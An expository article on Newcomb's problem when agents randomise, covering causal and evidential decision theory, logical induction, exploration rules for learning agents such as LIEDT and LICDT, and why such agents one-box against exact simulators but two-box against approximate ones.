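# Newcomb's problem with imperfect simulators and agents that randomise

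## Newcomb's problem, predictors and two kinds of randomness

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A predictor examines a player and then sets out two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The player may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The player knows these rules, knows that the predictor is very reliable, and chooses after the predictor has fixed the boxes' contents.

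William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly over it, with each half thinking the other half silly. One-boxing was more popular among the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* after Martin Gardner described the puzzle there in 1973. Nozick reported on their letters in Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 writers, 89 would one-box, 37 would two-box, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or thought the conditions impossible. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), Newcomb himself would have one-boxed, as he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

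Most of this debate concerns a player who chooses without randomising. The puzzle changes when the player sometimes picks at random, because even a predictor that knows the player very well may be unable to predict the random picks.

### The causal and the evidential argument

Write M for the million and K for the sure thousand. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | Opaque box full (one-boxing expected) | Opaque box empty (two-boxing expected) |
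|---|---|---|
| One-box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays K more than one-boxing. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the player cannot change that. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If p is the player's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K. The difference is K whatever p is, so a CDT agent two-boxes even if the predictor has a very long record of correct predictions.

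Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that gives the highest expected value when the agent conditions on taking it. One-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, and two-boxing is good evidence that it is empty. Let r be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same for both acts. Then:

- one-boxing is worth rM;
- two-boxing is worth (1 − r)(M + K) + rK, which simplifies to (1 − r)M + K.

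One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when rM > (1 − r)M + K, that is, when r > 1/2 + K/(2M). With Newcomb's amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, which many of the letter writers also found. At r = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At r = 0.99, it is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

So EDT and CDT recommend different choices as soon as the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Even if the prize were only ten times the sure sum, the accuracy above which EDT recommends taking one box would rise only to 0.55. Nozick thought that people would disagree only about a nearly infallible predictor, and that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this, and points out that philosophers commonly argue over predictors who are right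 90% or 95% of the time.

Nozick's case for two-boxing rests on a distinction between evidence and influence. In his example, a man may have inherited from his father a fatal gene that also produces a tendency towards scholarship. He would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because choosing academia would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career does not affect whether he has the gene. One-boxers then have to explain how the contents of the opaque box differ from the gene. Nozick conceded that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it. One-boxers can also point out that players who one-box leave richer on average.

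The evidential calculation requires r to be the player's own probability, given everything the player knows, and this condition matters a good deal once players randomise. r must also hold for each act separately, which is a stronger requirement than good overall accuracy. Neal gives the example of a game-show contestant who is a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked only whether she was one, and she knows that such students nearly always two-box. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

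### Players who choose at random

In a note in his 1969 essay, Nozick specifies that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the player will consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin or letting the colour of the next object they see decide. He repeated the rule in the 1974 column, where it covers any choice based on "some random event".

Nozick gives no reason for the rule, but the arithmetic suggests one. If the player follows a fair coin that the predictor cannot foresee, the predictor will be right about half the time. That is below the 0.5005 needed for the evidential argument to favour one-boxing, so the puzzle disappears. Under Nozick's rule, if the predictor foresees that a player will randomise, the player gets at most K, so nobody who wants the million will toss a coin, and the predictor can remain accurate. Wolpert and Benford argue more generally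 that a player who can set the probability of each act independently of the prediction has some control over the predictor's accuracy. For example, if a player two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction, the predictor cannot be perfectly accurate.

Neal finds the rule unmotivated, no better justified than emptying the box for any player who uses logarithms while deliberating. But one of Neal's own examples shows a second, more interesting problem that the rule prevents. In it, half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee any single random choice. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone else, and it is right for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. With r = 0.8, the formula favours one-boxing, giving it an expected payoff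 of $800,000 against $201,000 for two-boxing.

A player who knows that she is in the 0.8 group can deduce that the predictor expected her to one-box and that the million is in the box. The prediction is then right if her random device picks one-boxing and wrong if it picks two-boxing. One-boxing is worth M to her and two-boxing is worth M + K, so EDT favours two-boxing. The predictor is just as accurate as before, but the player now knows her own odds as well as the predictor does, so her act gives her no new evidence about what is in the box.

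One could keep the puzzle alive without penalising coin-tossers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post, lets the predictor foresee the probability p with which the player will one-box and fill the opaque box with that same probability. If the player's draw and the predictor's draw are independent, the expected payoff is

p²M + p(1 − p)(M + K) + (1 − p)²K = pM + (1 − p)K,

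which is highest at p = 1. Such a predictor needs only the player's probabilities, and Aaronson adds that quantum mechanics is therefore no obstacle to it in principle. Neal, discussing the same rule, observes that EDT now favours p = 1 and CDT favours p = 0, so the old quarrel continues, although the predictor's accuracy can sink to one half.

The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagines a much stronger predictor. The player has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing "as randomly as I could", and has always found a message in the opaque box that matched the choice. A predictor with that record must be able to predict or influence the source of the player's randomness, and whether this is possible depends on the kind of randomness.

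The question matters in practice for an agent that learns by exploration, occasionally choosing an act at random to find out what it yields. On a strict reading of Nozick's rule, the predictor would leave the box empty for this agent in every round, whatever the agent usually did, and all the agent could learn about one-boxing is that it pays nothing. To study how such agents learn, one has to drop the rule and specify what the predictor can and cannot foresee.

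### A coin toss and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. The output might depend on a coin toss that we did not see, in which case we can only find it out by looking. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, in which case we could work out the output by reasoning alone.

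The coin is an example of physical randomness. The agent does not compute its outcome, so running a perfect copy of the agent's program elsewhere would not reproduce it. Neal imagines a simulation that includes the room and the coin, but that is a simulation of much more than the agent. The digit of pi is an example of logical randomness, because mathematics fixes the bit but a reasoner with limited computing power cannot guess it better than chance. People can produce something similar in their heads. For example, Neal suggests one-boxing if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them, but anyone who simulated your thoughts in enough detail would get the same sum.

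Logical randomness is thus relative to a reasoner. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi almost at once, but to a person without one the digit is effectively random. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between a certain 0.6 and the value, 0 or 1, of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi. Standard Bayesian decision theory recommends only computing the digit and choosing accordingly, which no realistic agent can do. The sensible course is surely to treat the digit as a fair coin and take the 0.6. This assumes there is no shortcut, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in time that grows more slowly than n.

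Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is settled but not yet computed. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it, because its laws require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is in fact a 7, then every truth implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking took up this difficulty from the statistician L. J. Savage, who had noticed that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A reasoner with limited time should presumably assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given very remote decimal digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that learns to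 do this if the digits really are hard to predict.

### Exact and approximate simulators

An exact simulator is a predictor that runs the agent's whole computation, including the steps that produce its random bits. If the agent one-boxes whenever a particular distant digit of pi is odd, the simulator computes the same digit and reaches the same choice. The simulator needs about as much computing time as the agent has, and the method works only when the agent's randomness is logical.

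An approximate simulator models the agent's habits or probabilities but cannot reproduce every random bit. Aaronson's predictor of probabilities belongs here, however precisely it knows p. A simulator can fall short of exactness in several ways:

- It has too little computing time. It can work out what the agent usually does but cannot reach the digit that settles a random choice.
- It has no access to the random bits, because the agent gets them from a physical device or from a secret starting number.
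- Its model of the agent is coarse. Neal describes predictors who sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and expect each person to do what most of the category did before.
- There is noise in its output. It may run the agent's computation faultlessly and then, once in a hundred times, report the wrong act.

A noisy simulator and one that lacks only the agent's random bits might both be 99% accurate, yet they can err on different occasions. The noisy simulator can mispredict any action, including the agent's most settled habit. The simulator without the random bits is right whenever the agent acts from habit and goes wrong only when the agent explores.

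Even people who take simulators seriously are unsure how much such differences should matter. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the idea that an agent should treat an exact copy of itself as fully under its "logical control", with control dropping off sharply for models that are merely similar, but they leave open how this would work. Logical control is a form of acausal control, the disputed idea that a choice can settle facts it does not cause, such as what a copy of you does. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed as a rival to both CDT and EDT, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed.

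The puzzle is easiest to see with an agent that follows EDT and learns from its winnings over many rounds of Newcomb's problem. It explores in 1% of rounds, using remote digits of pi to decide when. This agent learns to one-box against an exact simulator, but it can learn to two-box against a simulator that predicts its habitual choices and misses only the random ones. It then wins about $1,000 a round instead of $1 million. Yet this simulator is right at least 99% of the time, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT is supposed to favour one-boxing. The forum post *Predictable Exploration* attributes this failure to how the agent learns, because exploring reveals what an act yields when the agent takes it unpredictably, while the million depends on what the predictor expected.

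## How a deterministic agent makes random choices and learns from them

A learning agent can find out what one-boxing yields only by sometimes one-boxing. But if the agent is a computer program with no random device, its code and inputs determine what it does on each occasion. It is then unclear what it would mean for the program to try a different act, or even what it would mean to ask what a different act would yield.

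### The value of an act the agent will not take

When EDT conditions on an act A, the probability of an outcome B is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take A, both probabilities are zero and the fraction is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will take, so EDT has nothing to compare. CDT avoids the division by supposing an intervention that sets the act without changing its causes. But Soares and Fallenstein find CDT underspecified too, because an accurate description of a program would be in terms of transistors, and nothing in it would be labelled as the act on which to intervene.

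The agent could instead look for proofs of what follows from each act, without using probabilities. The 5-and-10 problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5. To see why, let Q be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

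1. Suppose that Q has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of Q is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because logic counts "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So a proof of Q would make Q true, and the agent's own mathematical theory is strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if Q has a proof, then Q is true" also proves Q. The proof of Q therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

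The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and this statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. Further thought cannot correct the mistake, because the logic contains no error. Checking short proofs first helps in this simple case, but Demski and Garrabrant note that if one rewrites the environment in an equivalent but more complicated form, the shortest proof is again spurious.

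### Logical induction as a market

In a more complicated world, an agent usually cannot prove what its actions will lead to, so it has to estimate. To do this, it needs probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about itself. The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues uses a market to produce these probabilities. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the statement on that day, written Pₙ. Each day, a slow theorem-prover also adds to a list of proved statements.

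The traders in this market are programs that choose each day's purchases and sales in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents for ever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem-prover had proved the statement, gain 50 cents a day at no further risk. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that meet this standard.

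The most important result for randomising agents is about sequences that look random to a bounded reasoner. Such a sequence has one statement for each day, easy to write down but hard to decide. It is pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a fraction p of the statements is true, and the same fraction is true within every infinite selection that an efficient trader could pick out, even using the market's prices as a guide. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the n-th statement then converges to p. Roughly, if the price stayed below p, a trader could profit on average by continuing to buy.

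The inductor assigns a 10% probability to a 7 at a remote place in pi, which is one instance of this result. The probability for any particular digit moves to 0 or 1 when the theorem-prover reaches that digit. These guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long it takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It is best regarded as a model of an ideal reasoner with limited time.

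A deterministic agent's act on day n, written Aₙ, is the output of a known program, so its value is also a mathematical fact. The statement "Aₙ = 10" therefore has a price like any other statement, and the agent can look up that price before it acts.

### A false belief that nobody tests

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, puts the 5-and-10 problem into this market. The agent's utility Uₙ is Aₙ/10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Eₙ is the expected value according to the day's prices. The agent takes the $5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant shows that, with at least one logical inductor, this agent ends up taking the $5 every time instead of learning to take the $10.

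The example depends on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse, with all stakes returned, if their condition turns out false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of taking the $5 at about 0.5 and of taking the $10 at about 0. The first estimate is accurate, but the second is badly wrong. The agent compares them and takes the $5, so every bet about the $10 lapses. The rich trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders are too poor to move the price, and they can't get richer by betting on the $10 because their bets lapse too. Nobody exploits the market, so it still counts as a logical inductor.

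This is a worst case, since it shows only that at least one logical inductor misleads the agent. Sam Eisenstat commented on Garrabrant's post that one could fix this particular example by making the inductor respect basic logic and give probability 1 to everything already proved. He sees the example as standing for harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what its acts yield and has to generalise from experience. Another commenter asked whether it would be enough for the market to treat each act as having some minimum probability. Eisenstat replied that it would not, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

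### Predicting oneself and doing the opposite

To take the $10 at unpredictable times, a deterministic agent needs a source of randomness. Garrabrant has the agent produce it by consulting the market about its own act. In the simplest algorithm of this kind, the agent goes left or right each day by the following rule:

- if Pₙ(Aₙ = left) is less than 1/2, go left;
- otherwise, go right.

The agent predicts what it will do and then does the opposite. If the price of "left" were 40 cents, the agent would go left and each share would pay $1. If the price were 60 cents, the agent would go right and anyone who had sold a share would keep the 60 cents. If the price were clearly above or below 50 cents on infinitely many days, some trader could profit without limit. This cannot happen with a logical inductor, so the price converges to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that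 if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below p, the price converges to p.

Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader who saw a price of 49.99 cents would know that it was below 50 and that the agent was about to go left. Under the rule, a trader cannot switch abruptly from selling to buying at exactly 50 cents, and when the price is close enough to 50, no trader can reliably tell which side it is on. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to doubt it, and if you doubt it, you have reason to believe it. Your probability should end up so close to 80% that you cannot guess what the scanner will show.

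Replacing 1/2 in the rule with any other threshold p gives a biased bit, and the agent goes left with probability p. These bits are random only in a limited sense. The agent may go left for a very long run of days, and the overall frequency of left need not settle at p, although it keeps returning arbitrarily close to p. The same is true within any easily computed selection of days. The bits are also logically random, so an exact simulator, which computes the same prices, reproduces them.

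With this device the agent can be made to test its beliefs. Suppose that going left always wins and going right wins half the time. An agent that simply picks the act with the higher estimated chance of winning may go right for ever, because the market wrongly puts the chance of winning on the left near zero and the agent never goes there. The improved rule has two extra clauses, with ε (epsilon) a small number such as 0.01:

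- if Pₙ(Aₙ = left) is less than ε, go left;
- if Pₙ(Aₙ = right) is less than ε, go right;
- otherwise, take the act with the higher estimated chance of winning.

This agent learns to go left with probability 1 − ε. Garrabrant adds the same clauses to the agent in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent habitually takes the $5. The price of "Aₙ = 10" cannot stay below one cent, because the agent takes the $10 whenever the price falls below that. So the agent takes the $10 about once in a hundred rounds. Each time, the rich trader must settle contracts that were priced as though the $10 were worth nothing. The $10 turns out to be worth 1, and the trader pays the difference. Eventually the trader can no longer afford to hold the estimate down. The estimate rises above 0.5, and the agent then habitually takes the $10.

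Garrabrant likens exploration to the chicken rule for agents that rely on proofs, which tells an agent to take any act that it can prove it will not take. If the agent's mathematical theory is consistent, it contains no such proof, because the agent would respond by taking the act, which would make the proof's conclusion false. The rule therefore protects the agent without ever being triggered. An agent that relies on probabilities, however, has to take the inferior act in some small fraction of rounds.

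### Two agents that explore

Researchers have used logical induction to build one agent modelled on EDT and another modelled on CDT. They call them LIEDT and LICDT, where LI stands for logical inductor. Both agents decide when to explore by means of a self-referential sentence Sₙ, which is true exactly when its own price is low:

Sₙ ↔ Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε.

By the theorem on self-referential statements, the price of Sₙ converges to ε, so neither the agent nor any other polynomial-time reasoner can predict exploration much better than by assigning it probability ε. When Sₙ is true, the agent explores, and it can then choose the act it considers least likely given that it is exploring. The agent is again predicting itself and doing something else, which here stops it from neglecting any act. In the long run, it takes each of the |A| available acts with a frequency of at least ε/|A|. With two acts and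 ε = 0.01, that is at least once every 200 rounds on average.

When Sₙ is false, the agents choose as follows:

- LIEDT takes the act a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a), the expected utility given that it takes a;
- LICDT takes the act a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ), the expected utility given that it takes a while exploring.

LICDT's estimates count as causal because the agent learns them from acts it takes at random, much as doctors in a clinical trial assign treatments at random. If patients chose their own treatment, the sicker ones might prefer the stronger drug, and the drug would look worse than it is. Random assignment removes this link between sickness and treatment. Similarly, an act that the agent takes at random should have no connection with whatever usually accompanies it, so the agent can attribute what follows to the act itself.

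LIEDT and LICDT can differ only in their estimates for the habitual act. LIEDT takes its other acts only when it explores, so for those acts it has the same evidence as LICDT and makes the same estimates. For the habitual act, LIEDT uses all its experiences, while LICDT uses only those from exploration. If exploration is split evenly between two acts at ε = 0.01, those make up only about one in 200 of LIEDT's experiences of that act. If an act's payoff depends only on the act, and no two acts have the same payoff, both agents end up making the same choices. They can disagree only if the habitual act yields something different when the agent takes it at random.

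The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat ordinary rounds as a separate kind of situation, and so fail to apply what it had learned from exploring to those rounds.

### Why exploration cannot simply fade out

An agent that chooses between two acts and always explores at a rate of ε = 0.01 will take the worse act in at least 0.5% of rounds, however long it runs. Garrabrant warns that for an agent with many decisions to make, the occasional bad act could be disastrous. It seems natural to let the agent explore less as it learns more.

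*Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a forum post that writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, shows why this is harder than it looks. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the probabilities for all days add up to 1. The agent then explores only once on average, and a rich trader protecting a false belief can easily afford that. With a rate of 1/n, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but exploration can still fail if the trader defends its false belief only on days that are powers of two. The rate on the k-th of those days is 2⁻ᵏ, so the rates on those days again have a finite sum. The trader can therefore keep the agent from a good act on all but a finite number of those days without running out of money. This is especially harmful if the agent's most important decisions fall on those days.

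When exploration depends on a price, as in the rule for going left or right, traders can even prevent it on some days. Suppose the agent goes left if the price of "left" is below 1/n. A second trader can hold the price just above that threshold on a sparse enough set of days. It pays slightly more than 1/n each time for a share that turns out to be worthless, but the days are so far apart that its total loss stays small. The agent never goes left on those days, so the false belief is not tested.

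This argument applies to any exploration rate that shrinks towards zero and is quick to compute, because a trader who can compute the rate can also find a set of days on which it adds up to a finite amount. *Density Zero Exploration* instead considers every infinite set X of days that a trader could efficiently pick out, and gives each a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the k-th day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. Over each set, these probabilities add up to at least p(X) times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so no trader can protect a false belief on all the days in any such set. The overall rate of exploration still falls to zero, but the schedule cannot be quick to compute.

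A follow-up post, *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018), identified a gap in the obvious proof that an agent keeps exploring for ever even as its exploration rate fades. The proof uses a hypothetical trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today" and profits if exploration stops. If the trader learns only much later whether the agent explored, its potential debts may grow without limit while it waits. If it waits for the news before selling more, it sells too little to make an unlimited profit. The post's author later decided this was a minor issue, because the proof works if the agent always learns whether it explored, within a delay that is easy to compute.

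No exploration schedule solves the problem of irreversible acts. If some act would destroy everything of value, the agent should never take it, so it can't try every act infinitely often. Oesterheld and colleagues instead have the agent test hypotheses that predict specific rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and it follows those whose predicted rewards it receives.

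### Knowledge from rare accidents

Two years before *Logical Induction* appeared, Soares and Fallenstein doubted that making an agent uncertain about its own acts would solve the problem. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent is damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset, so the best act looks bad to EDT and the agent keeps to the inferior one. The probabilities are all well defined and may even be accurate, but they describe what happens when an accident causes the act, and the agent needs to know what would happen if it chose the act deliberately.

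Planned exploration answers part of this objection, because the agent's records of the rarely taken act do not come from rounds in which its circuits were failing. But the general worry remains. As Garrabrant points out, an agent that explores can take the same act either because it looks best or because the exploration rule calls for it. The computation may take longer in one case than in the other. More importantly, other agents may be able to predict the act in only one of these cases.

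Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants to hire someone who would not steal. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may fail to foresee the theft, or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. The agent's records then show that stealing leads to good outcomes. LIEDT and LICDT would both rely on these records, since neither has any other experience of stealing. But if the agent decided to steal habitually, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

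In many decisions, an action has the same result whether the agent takes it from habit or at random. A $10 bill is worth $10 either way, so the agent learns what it needs to know by exploring. Exploration can mislead the agent when something in the environment responds to the exploration itself, as in a game called Troll Bridge, or to how the agent chooses, as the interviewer and Newcomb's predictor do.

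## Why the agent one-boxes against an exact simulator and two-boxes against an approximate one

Suppose an agent plays 10,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem. It one-boxes by habit but explores by two-boxing in 1% of rounds, which it chooses using remote digits of pi. It then compares the average payoff of each act and adopts the better one as its habit for the next 10,000 rounds.

An exact simulator computes the same digits as the agent, so it predicts all 100 exploratory acts. It fills the opaque box in the 9,900 rounds in which the agent one-boxes and leaves it empty in the 100 in which the agent two-boxes. One-boxing therefore pays $1,000,000 every time and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent continues to one-box except when exploring. It averages $990,010 per round.

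An approximate simulator can predict from the agent's habit but can't compute the digits in time. It therefore predicts one-boxing in every round and always fills the box. One-boxing still pays $1,000,000, but two-boxing now pays $1,001,000. The agent averages $1,000,010 a round, which is more than it earns from the exact simulator. Because two-boxing earned $1,000 more than one-boxing in the agent's records, it becomes the agent's new habit.

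The predictor then adapts, predicting two-boxing in each of the next 10,000 rounds and leaving the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 in each of the 9,900 rounds in which it two-boxes and nothing in the 100 in which it explores one-boxing, so its average falls to $990 per round. Two-boxing still looks better by $1,000, so the agent has no reason to switch back. The predictor would put the million in the box again only if the agent one-boxed habitually, which its exploration never tests.

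An agent that starts with the opposite habit ends up in the same place:

| Simulator | Agent's habit | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average per round | Next habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 | One-box |
| Exact | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,990 | One-box |
| Approximate | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,010 | Two-box |
| Approximate | Two-box | $0 | $1,000 | $990 | Two-box |

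The approximate simulator is right in 99% of rounds under either habit, but it errs only when the agent explores. While the agent habitually one-boxes, the simulator always predicts one-boxing, so it is wrong every time the agent two-boxes. The evidential calculation that favours one-boxing at r = 0.99 assumes 99% accuracy for each act separately, which does not hold here. The agent applies EDT correctly. Given its one-boxing habit, the box is certain to be full whichever act it takes, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

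The causal agent LICDT, which judges acts only by the results of exploratory rounds, behaves like LIEDT if its exploration sometimes picks each act. Against the exact simulator, exploratory one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and exploratory two-boxing pays $1,000, so LICDT one-boxes. A textbook CDT agent, which starts out knowing that its act cannot affect the box, would still two-box. Against the approximate simulator, LICDT two-boxes. For agents that learn this way, the kind of simulator matters more than the choice between causal and evidential decision theory.

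### What the example takes for granted

The agent loses by switching to two-boxing only if the predictor adapts. If the predictor always expected one-boxing, perhaps because it relied on an old file about the agent, the switch would be correct and would earn $1,001,000 a round. If the predictor took 100 rounds to notice the switch, the agent would gain up to $100,000 in total, then lose almost ten times as much in the next round.

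The agent is also short-sighted. It wants the highest payoff in the present round and ignores how its habit affects later ones. If the predictor learns from the agent's past acts, those acts have an ordinary causal effect on later predictions. A patient agent that understood this would give up $1,000 a round to keep the predictor expecting one-boxing, and CDT would approve. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly adopt the short-sighted aim in their theory of learning agents. This aim makes sense if the repeated rounds are meant to supply evidence about how to make a single decision, not to give the agent a reputation to protect. A patient agent would also lack this reason to one-box if the predictor read its program and ignored its past acts.

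The example also assumes that the agent judges its acts only by the latest 10,000 rounds. Suppose it instead pools its records from the first 20,000 rounds, 10,000 with each habit. It has then one-boxed 9,900 times for $1,000,000 and 100 times for nothing, an average of $990,000. It has two-boxed 100 times for $1,001,000 and 9,900 times for $1,000, an average of $11,000. These averages are the values that the evidential formula gives at r = 0.99. The agent would go back to one-boxing, and if it kept pooling all its records, it would keep that habit for almost a billion rounds before the average for two-boxing reached the average for one-boxing.

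So the agent that pools its records does far better, but only because it overlooks what it knows about its current habit. The pooled averages are the right estimates for an observer who doesn't know that habit, but EDT requires the agent to use all its information. The agent is like Neal's player who knows that she belongs to the group that one-boxes 80% of the time. Once she knows this, her act gives her no further evidence about the box.

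*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, a forum post of 2017, turns this observation into a theorem. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which an agent takes its various acts. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent knows its own mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts.
- It gives every act at least a small probability, so that the conditional expectations exist.
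- Nothing except the mixed strategy directly influences the act.

The predictor may have studied whatever led the agent to adopt its mixed strategy. But since the agent already knows its strategy, the act it draws gives it no further evidence about those causes. Conditioning on the act and intervening on it then give the same expected payoffs, so EDT and CDT permit the same mixed strategies. In Newcomb's problem, under both theories, the agent should two-box except when it explores.

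An exact simulator is different because its prediction depends on the random bits as well as on the mixed strategy. The theorem allows the prediction to be correlated with the bits only if the causal model treats it as an effect of them. If the model treats the prediction as an effect of the act in this way, CDT and EDT still agree, but both recommend one-boxing. The post's author later became much less optimistic about its broader thesis, that agents with enough self-knowledge have only one usable notion of what would happen if they acted differently. The reason was XOR Blackmail, a problem that the post's framework cannot represent.

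### A predictor that knows everything the agent knows

One might suspect that the agent goes wrong only because the approximate simulator is the weaker reasoner of the two. Garrabrant shows that a predictor with exactly the agent's own knowledge is enough. He returns to the agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and explores with probability ε, but gives it a new utility function:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

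Here Aₙ is 5 or 10, depending on which bill the agent takes, and Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the probability the market assigns to the agent taking the $5. The agent gets a little more for taking the $10 and much more if the market assigned a high probability to its taking the $5. Taking the $5 therefore corresponds to one-boxing and taking the $10 to two-boxing, with the market as the predictor. Since the agent bases its decisions on this market, the predictor and the agent have the same beliefs.

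Dividing by 1,000 only keeps the utility between 0 and 1, so we can leave out the division and count in points. Suppose the agent habitually takes the $5 and explores in 1% of rounds. The market's probability for the $5 is then about 0.99. Taking the $5 is worth 5 + 99 = 104 points, and when the agent explores and takes the $10, it gets 10 + 99 = 109. It learns that the $10 is better and changes its habit. The market's probability for the $5 then falls to about 0.01, so the $10 is worth 11 points and the $5 is worth 6. The agent now usually gets 11 points instead of 104, but the $10 still looks better by 5 points.

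Garrabrant explains that, within any one round, the market's probability is a constant that the agent can look up. This probability is the same whether or not the agent explores, because the market has no information about when the agent will explore. The agent therefore correctly concludes that its action does not affect the large reward.

This version also fixes the problem with pooled records, where an agent that averages over all its rounds, regardless of what probability the market gave in each, might conclude that taking the $5 pays better. The market's probability is available in every round, as is the rule that taking the $10 is worth 5 points more than taking the $5, whatever that probability is. A trader who noticed this could presumably profit from any lasting estimate that didn't reflect it.

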